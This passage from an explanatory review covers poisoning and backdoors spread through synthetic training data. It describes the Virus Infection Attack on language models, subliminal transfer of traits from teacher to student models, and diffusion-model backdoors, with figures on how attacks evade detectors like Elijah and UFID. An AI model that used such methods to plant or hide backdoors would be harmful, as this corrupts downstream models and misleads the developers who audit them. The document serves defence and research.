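The Virus Infection Attack (VIA) removes this obstacle by placing the poison inside answers to unrelated questions. For example, a travel plan in the training data might contain a sentence about the politician, and a maths solution might mention the false constant. The upstream model learns to insert such sentences into its answers in general, so they appear even in response to ordinary questions. For a backdoor, the inserted text describes the trigger and the response the attacker wants.

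The table gives the attack success rate on the upstream model, then the share of its generated answers that contained the poison. The last column covers a mixture of half ordinary and half embedded poison, which Liang and colleagues tested only for backdoors.

| Poison | Ordinary | VIA | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| False value of e | 100% / 0.22% | 94.7% / 62.4% | – |
| Best company | 5.3% / 0.06% | 68.4% / 87.8% | – |
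| Backdoor: harmful requests | 85.9% / 0.05% | 89.9% / 64.5% | 77.4% / 46.4% |
| Backdoor: negative responses | 99.5% / 0.15% | 56.6% / 53.0% | 100% / 70.8% |
| Backdoor: refusals | 100% / 0.02% | 58.3% / 56.9% | 100% / 78.7% |

Embedding all of the poison made two of the three backdoors much weaker upstream, but the mixture restored them. Embedding also works only if the attacker chooses the position well. With one simple choice of position, only 0.2% to 1.3% of answers contained the poison.

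Liang and colleagues report that attack success rates were comparable in downstream and upstream models. They also repeated the process for five generations, each trained on answers from the one before. Ordinary attacks lost much of their success after the first generation, while VIA's success remained stable and sometimes rose. They graph these downstream results without listing exact rates, and caution that the mixture's high upstream success may not carry over to downstream models.

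The share of infected answers probably overstates the harm. It includes every answer that contains the poisoned sentence, even if the rest of the answer contradicts it. In one published example, the model writes that e is 3.14 and then adds that this is actually the value of π. A downstream model trained on that answer might learn the correction.

The sentences are also conspicuous. For example, one generated letter to an estate agent includes a remark about the politician. If 62% of answers contain the poison, someone who reads three at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it. The attacker can use a language model to write linking sentences that make the remark fit better. In the three tests on topics, this lowered the share of infected answers to between 14% and 58%. At 14%, a reader would need to read about 20 answers to have the same chance of seeing the poison.

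Automatic detection was less reliable. Liang and colleagues tried a detector that flags sudden stretches of improbable words. It found 87% of the poisoned training examples when the attacker had inserted the text at a random position, but only 29% when the attacker had chosen the position carefully and added linking sentences. It also flagged about 14% of clean examples. Searching for the same sentence in many unrelated answers might work better, unless the attacker varies the wording.

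### When poison grows and when it dies out

A simple calculation shows why ordinary poison fades and VIA persists. Suppose that the poisoned share of each generated dataset is r times the share in the data its generator trained on. If the original share is p₀, the share after n generations is

pₙ = p₀ · rⁿ

The poison dies out if r is below 1 and spreads if r is above 1. The shares below start from 2%.

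| r | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.22% | 0.024% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 16% | 64% |

The experiments give a value of r for one generation.

| Case | Share in training data | Share in generated data | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, ordinary poison (false value of e) | 2% | 0.22% | 0.11 |
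| Replay, trigger that varies with the image | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Replay, wrong labels | 25% | 24% | 0.96 |
| Language model, VIA (false value of e) | 2% | 62.4% | 31 |

Trigger amplification in diffusion models is another case with r above 1. The 24% replay figure for wrong labels is an upper estimate because it includes some malformed images.

With r = 0.11 and 5,000 examples per generation, the generated data would contain 11 poisoned examples at first, then about one, and then probably none. This fits the decline of ordinary attacks in the five-generation test. But poison can still do damage for a generation or two when r is below 1, since Eidolon succeeded half the time with about 50 triggered images among 10,000.

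r cannot stay far above 1, because the share of poisoned answers cannot exceed 100%. Once 62.4% of the answers contain the poison, r can be at most 1.6 in the next generation. The poisoned share should therefore rise steeply and then level off, which agrees with the stable success rates Liang and colleagues observed for VIA.

Clean data slows the spread. If a fraction s of the next training set comes from the generator and the rest is clean, the multiplier falls from r to s · r. With r = 1.5, an equal mixture of generated and clean data lowers it to 0.75, and the poison dies out. With r = 31, the developer would have to keep generated answers to about 3% of the training set to get the same result.

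The number of generations in generative replay depends on the design. Kang and colleagues gave each task its own generator, which trained once on that task's real data, so the poison passed through only one generator however many tasks followed. They chose this design because it is harder to attack. Some systems keep a single generator and retrain it partly on its own output, which adds a generation with every task. If r stayed at 0.96, wrong labels that began as 25% of a task's examples would still make up about 17% of them after ten generations.

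### Subliminal learning: a trait with no visible poison

The calculation assumes that someone could count the poisoned examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case with no poisoned examples to count, which they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher language model to be obsessed with an animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded any answer containing anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a student model on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named cats.

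The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning both start from the same trained weights. A proposed explanation is that a model's words and numbers are entangled. The same weights affect many outputs, so making one more likely also makes some unrelated ones more likely. The teacher's bias towards cats slightly changes the numbers it generates, and training a student to generate those numbers biases it towards cats too. A student with different weights would have different entanglements, which would explain why the base model matters.

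The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families but not in Llama 3.1. It appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction sets how complex it can be. When the preference was for wolves, one Qwen student mentioned them in 1% of its answers at a very low rank, 50% at a medium rank and 22% at a high one, compared with 9% for the untrained model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

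They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour, but this may not be true of every model. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service trains its models.

The student's behaviour also depended on its system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with that prompt, 13% with an empty prompt and 1% with a prompt that identified it as Qwen. The training prompt thus worked much like a backdoor trigger, and a developer who tested this student with an empty prompt would have seen little wrong.

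### What subliminal learning means for filtering

A content filter, however strict, cannot remove the trait from these lists, because they contain only numbers and no individual list shows any sign of it. VIA's poison is readable text, so a better filter could find more of it.

Developers can avoid the known form of subliminal learning by generating data with a teacher whose base model differs from the student's. This rules out the common practice of using one fine-tuned version of an open model to train another. Using different base models doesn't protect against VIA, whose poison can transfer to any student.

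Developers could also filter the training data by prediction. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that eliminated the effect by excluding the numbers on which teacher and student made different predictions. This requires comparing the two models' predictions, which is impossible if the teacher's owner provides only finished text. It may also discard useful data, because the student often has the most to learn where it disagrees with the teacher.

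## Defences and what each can see

Filtering language-model data by prediction depends on what the defender can inspect, as do other defences. The defender may have access to the generator, the data it produced or the model trained on that data, or may know only where the generator came from.

### Elijah: reconstructing the trigger

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first method for finding and removing backdoors in diffusion models. The method needs the generator's weights and targets BadDiffusion and two related attacks, in which a pattern in the starting noise makes the generator produce one fixed picture.

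The first step is to recover the pattern. These attacks train the model to shift its predictions in proportion to the trigger, so Elijah searches for a pattern τ with this property by minimising

‖average of ε̂(ε + τ, T) − λτ‖

Here ε is random noise, T is the noisiest step, and λ sets how large a shift to expect. The average prediction for random noise is about zero, so an all-zero pattern almost satisfies the formula too. The result can therefore depend on where the search starts.

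Next, Elijah adds τ to many sheets of noise, generates an image from each, and measures how much the images differ:

S = average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs of images

A low S suggests a backdoor. Elijah also measures how noisy the images are, because a clean model usually produces poor images from shifted noise. The defender can train a small classifier on these two scores, using models with known backdoors. A defender who has only clean models can instead set a threshold that wrongly flags, say, 5% of them.

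The last step retrains the model. Elijah keeps a frozen copy, ε̂_old, and minimises

‖ε̂(ε + τ) − ε̂_old(ε)‖ + ‖ε̂(ε) − ε̂_old(ε)‖ + ordinary training loss

The first term makes the model treat noise with the pattern like ordinary noise, and the second preserves its normal behaviour. With these two terms alone, the attacker's trigger stopped working within 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the attacker's picture. Longer retraining might fix this but could damage image quality, so An and colleagues added the ordinary training loss. Elijah repairs the model by retraining, although Wang and colleagues, who built BadRSSD, describe it as a pruning method.

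An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. It classified 98% to 100% of them correctly, depending on the attack and type of model, and its repairs cut attack success by at least 96%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean data left the backdoor almost fully effective. An attacker who knew about Elijah and trained against its repair step failed to plant a backdoor.

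The repair worked equally well with real images and with images that the backdoored model had generated from ordinary noise. A defender without training data can therefore use generated images, but only if the model's ordinary output is clean. A Data-Chain generator adds its pattern to ordinary pictures of golf balls, so retraining on them would reinforce the backdoor.

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that two earlier detection methods often fail when the poisoning rate is low or the trigger is hard to reconstruct. Its own method, PureDiffusion, checks several denoising steps for the shift the trigger causes, whereas Elijah, an earlier method, checks only the first.

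### Checking inputs and outputs: DisDet, UFID and Diff-Cleanse

*DisDet* (2024) describes a simpler test of whether the starting noise has the distribution expected of random noise. It also presents a trigger that evades the test.

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues) checks each request without access to the model's weights. It makes several versions of the input by adding a little noise or, for a prompt, a random phrase such as "Iron Man". If the resulting images are still very similar, a trigger is probably controlling them, and UFID rejects the request. It ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one almost every time for generators without prompts, and about 90% of the time for generators with prompts or other conditions. Each check requires generating a batch of images.

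The mathematical argument for UFID assumes that a generator's clean outputs vary more than its backdoored ones. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may want a class of pictures instead of a single picture, and they add further signals for this case.

*Diff-Cleanse* (2024) detects backdoors by looking for a loss of variety in the generated images, then prunes the parts of the network linked to the backdoor. It reports close to 100% detection and complete removal of backdoors. The paper notes that an attacker who knows the method could train a model whose internal activations differ less between clean and triggered noise.

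Changing the prompt can stop some word triggers. In an example from *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024), a backdoored model drew a dog for "beautiful car" but a car for "beautful car". In many tests, such small changes reduced attack success from 100% to zero. But Eidolon uses misspellings as triggers, so a defence that adds random typing errors could activate it.

For generators that take an image as input, *DADet* (2025) reports an F1 score of 99% for detecting backdoor attacks and above 84% for detecting adversarial examples. The F1 score combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct.

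### Elijah against TEMPO-Diffusion and DIFF2

Aiken and colleagues tested Elijah on the TEMPO-Diffusion generators they had used to poison classifiers. For each dataset and each of four values of λ, they made 15 attempts to recover the noise pattern, five on each of three generators. They counted an attempt as successful if the recovered pattern produced a higher share of poisoned images than ordinary noise did. The table also gives the average increase in percentage points.

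| Dataset | Rate with ordinary noise | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 (+6.0) | 6 of 15 (+32.6) |
| GTSRB | 13.5% | 15 of 15 (+21.1) | 15 of 15 (+20.7) | 15 of 15 (+16.2) | 13 of 15 (+59.8) |
| CALISA | 10.7% | 11 of 15 (+12.1) | 12 of 15 (+12.8) | 13 of 15 (+21.5) | 12 of 15 (+39.0) |

Every attempt failed on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.5, Elijah's original setting. Elijah did much better on the traffic signs, but these success rates overstate how useful it was, because the researchers already knew which class they had poisoned and Elijah searches one class at a time. A defender who didn't know the class would have to search every class and then look for something suspicious among the generated images.

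On CALISA, five searches for each of the 40 classes, with 512 images per search, would produce 102,400 images to inspect. Inspecting the generator's ordinary output would take far less work. With the same fast sampling method, the attack whose square appeared least often still put it in 3.9% of the affected class's images, so 76 images per class, or 3,040 in total, would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

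Aiken and colleagues did not test DisDet, UFID or Diff-Cleanse. They argue that DisDet looks for unusual noise, which their attack does not need, and that UFID and Diff-Cleanse look for unusually similar outputs, whereas the generators in their attack place the square on many different pictures.

Li and colleagues argue that Elijah cannot work against DIFF2 either, because it searches for the trigger in the starting noise, where DIFF2 does not place it, and relies on triggered inputs producing similar outputs. Under DIFF2, different triggered images remain different after purification. They did not test this, but Elijah's poor results against BadRSSD, which also hides its backdoor outside the starting noise, give the argument some support.

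### Varied and plausible outputs

Elijah, UFID and Diff-Cleanse all rely on triggered outputs being unusually similar to one another. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker wants the generator to produce one offensive picture, but an attacker who wants to poison a classifier needs many different pictures that look like ordinary training data and share only a small patch or a faint texture.

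The BackdoorDM benchmark shows how much backdoors differ in their effect on the picture. Lin and colleagues sort them by whether the generator produces a fixed image, adds a patch, adds an object, replaces an object or changes the style. They also measure how much of the rest of the prompt the picture still follows. In a test that turned dogs into cats, an attack called RickRolling succeeded 96.8% of the time but kept only 5.5% of the other details, while EvilEdit succeeded 61.1% of the time and kept 85.3%.

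T2IShield, one of the four defences in the benchmark, checks for anomalies in cross-attention. In an ordinary prompt, each word has its own attention pattern over the image, but some triggers make the patterns of all the words look alike. Lin and colleagues saw this clearly with an attack that produced a fixed image, but not with EvilEdit. They suggest checking instead for mismatches between individual words and the objects generated, such as a cat appearing for the word "dog".

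BackdoorDM evaluates its nine attacks by the pictures the generator produces, so it does not show which defences would protect a classifier trained on those pictures. Wang and colleagues point out a similar gap for systems that use a diffusion model's internal features.

A method that looks for traces in the weights does not need similar outputs. Pan et al. found that planting a backdoor in a text-to-image model causes abnormal gradient accumulation in parts of the network, and that only some denoising steps matter for the attack. Their detector uses both signs, and its best detection rate was 99.8%. These findings also help attackers, because the same study used them to plant backdoors up to 15 times faster with 82% less graphics memory.

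*Backdoor Sentinel* also looks at individual denoising steps. An auditor monitors the noise predictions while the model generates images, and the provider then retrains the model only at the suspicious steps. TEMPO-Diffusion might leave traces at particular steps because it limits its attack to a window of them, but Aiken and colleagues tested only the Elijah defence.

### Filtering the generated data

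A team that cannot inspect the generator can still inspect its images. Outlier filters assume that poisoned images are a minority and differ from the rest of their class. The Data-Chain Backdoor can violate the first assumption by putting its pattern into every synthetic image of the target class. If the team adds real photographs, a filter that divides the class into two groups might only separate real images from generated ones, as it could with a clean generator.

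Removing duplicates would catch a generator that repeats one planted picture, as the poisoned ControlNets do, but it would miss Eidolon's patched dog images, which are all different. Label checks and content filters can also fail. The vision-language model BLIP accepted almost all of Eidolon's wrong labels, and NVIDIA's guardrails did not stop videos of a robot picking up the wrong object.

*DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) tries to repair the dataset instead of only removing suspicious images. It first trains a classifier on the suspect data, so that the classifier learns any backdoor there. It then purifies each image five times with a diffusion model and saves ten intermediate versions each time, which gives 50 versions per image.

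If the classifier gives all 50 purified versions of an image the original label, the image is probably clean. If a bird with a trigger is labelled "airplane", the classifier starts labelling it "bird" once purification removes the trigger. DataElixir treats an image as suspicious if the second most common label appears at least five times among the 50 versions, and as poisoned if the labels settle on one that differs from the original.

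DataElixir then looks for the attacker's target class. That class should contain unusually many suspicious images, and their purified versions should show many different objects. Finally, it replaces the poisoned images with purified versions and corrects their labels, using a newly trained classifier for the difficult cases.

The table shows average results on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned. The first two filters look for unusual patterns in the classifier's internal activations, and the next two use the training loss.

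| Method | Poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 48.5% | 48.7% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 60.9% | 7.0% | 78.8% | 90.5% |
| ABL | 59.5% | 3.4% | 12.2% | 86.7% |
| DBD | 41.2% | 5.4% | 16.8% | 76.1% |
| DataElixir | 97.9% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 93.4% |

Activation clustering did no better than random guessing. Even a filter that finds nearly all the poisoned images may not stop an attack. On TinyImageNet, spectral signatures found 94.5% of the images poisoned with a simple patch and flagged no clean ones, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. The missed images made up about 0.55% of the original training set.

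DataElixir mainly detects labels that change when the trigger disappears, so it is less suited to clean-label attacks, which keep labels correct. Zhou and colleagues tested one, LC, but it succeeded at most 11.4% of the time against any defence in the table, so it was not a demanding test. DataElixir weakened InvLBA, another clean-label attack, but did not stop it.

The purifying model must also be free of the poison it is meant to remove. When Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on images with the BadNets patch, the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time after purification. The success rates of four other attacks fell to 1.5% or less, and the BadNets trigger did not spread to the datasets poisoned by those attacks. A suspect generator therefore can't be relied on to clean its own output.

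The purifying model doesn't need to be trained on the same kind of images it cleans. A model trained on celebrity faces reduced the success rates of five attacks on CIFAR-10 to below 1.5%, although clean accuracy fell to about 90%. This makes it easier to find a purifier from an unrelated source. At the default settings, each image needs 750 denoising steps, so cleaning 10,000 images takes 7.5 million runs of the network.

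### Inspecting the downstream model

The defender can also test the finished classifier, but the Data-Chain Backdoor got past Neural Cleanse, which assumes a small trigger, and gradual pruning, which assumes the backdoor has its own neurons.

Retraining makes fewer assumptions about the trigger, but it requires enough trusted photographs. Testing accuracy on held-out real photographs would not reveal the backdoor.

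None of these methods would help if the backdoor were in a purifier or a robot's world model, because the classifier or planner itself would be clean. The defender would have to examine the generator instead, as the entropy test for DIFF2 does.

### Supply-chain measures

Checksums and digital signatures protect against someone swapping a model file during distribution, but not against a malicious publisher or an honest one who trained the model on poisoned data.

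Records of origin are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a team has recorded which model, prompt and random seed produced each training image, it can find and remove everything that came from a poisoned generator, then retrain the affected classifiers. The generator's publisher would need similar records of its training data and base models, but a dishonest publisher can falsify them.

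Using several generators dilutes the poison, but this may not be enough. In Eidolon's default test, about 500 of 10,000 images had the trigger. If five generators each produced a fifth of the images and only one was poisoned, about 100 images would have the trigger, and Eidolon still succeeded 83.5% of the time with that many.

Training a separate classifier on each generator's images and letting the classifiers vote may work better. With three classifiers, two clean ones can outvote the one with the backdoor, provided they usually agree on the right answer. Classifying an image then takes three times as much computation. The generators must also be independent, since three variants of one poisoned base model could all pass on the same backdoor.

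### Malicious files and poisoned generators

Li and colleagues support their concern about poisoned purifiers by citing the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. Those models posed a different threat because their files hid code that could run when someone loaded them. Such code could let an attacker take over a computer without changing the model's predictions. File formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, block this kind of attack, but the numbers can still contain a backdoor.

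The evidence that poisoned generators can harm downstream models comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers built the generators and trained the classifiers themselves. The experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not how often attackers try them. In 2023, An and colleagues illustrated the danger with a hypothetical facial-expression recogniser that learns from a biased generator's synthetic faces. A real case could be hard to recognise, because the classifier would work normally until someone used the trigger.

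### What a small team can do

A small team that wants synthetic training images can avoid some of the risk cheaply. The costs below are rough estimates for a 40-class dataset.

| Measure | Cost | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an official model instead of downloading an unknown variant | About one GPU-hour | Backdoors that a stranger added to the variant | Poison in the official model or the team's own photographs |
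| Check signatures and use a format that stores only numbers | A few minutes | Swapped files and hidden code | Backdoors in the published weights |
| Look at 76 images per class | Just under an hour at one second each | Wrong objects and visible patches | Faint textures and rarer patches |
| Compare average images from two generators | Generating 1,000 images of each class with both | A faint pattern that stays the same | A pattern that changes with each image |
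| Finish training on trusted real photographs | A short extra training run | Some backdoors already in the classifier | Backdoors that survive retraining |

Comparing average images is an untested idea, but it could reveal faint fixed patterns. If a pixel's brightness typically varies by 60 levels between pictures, its average over 1,000 pictures varies by only about 60/√1,000 ≈ 2 levels, so a pattern several levels strong could become visible. The team would have to compare each class with the same class from an unrelated generator, because average pictures of golf balls and churches differ even without such a pattern.

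A faint pattern that varies between images and appears only on correctly labelled ones could pass every check in the table, especially if the team has too few real photographs to retrain reliably.
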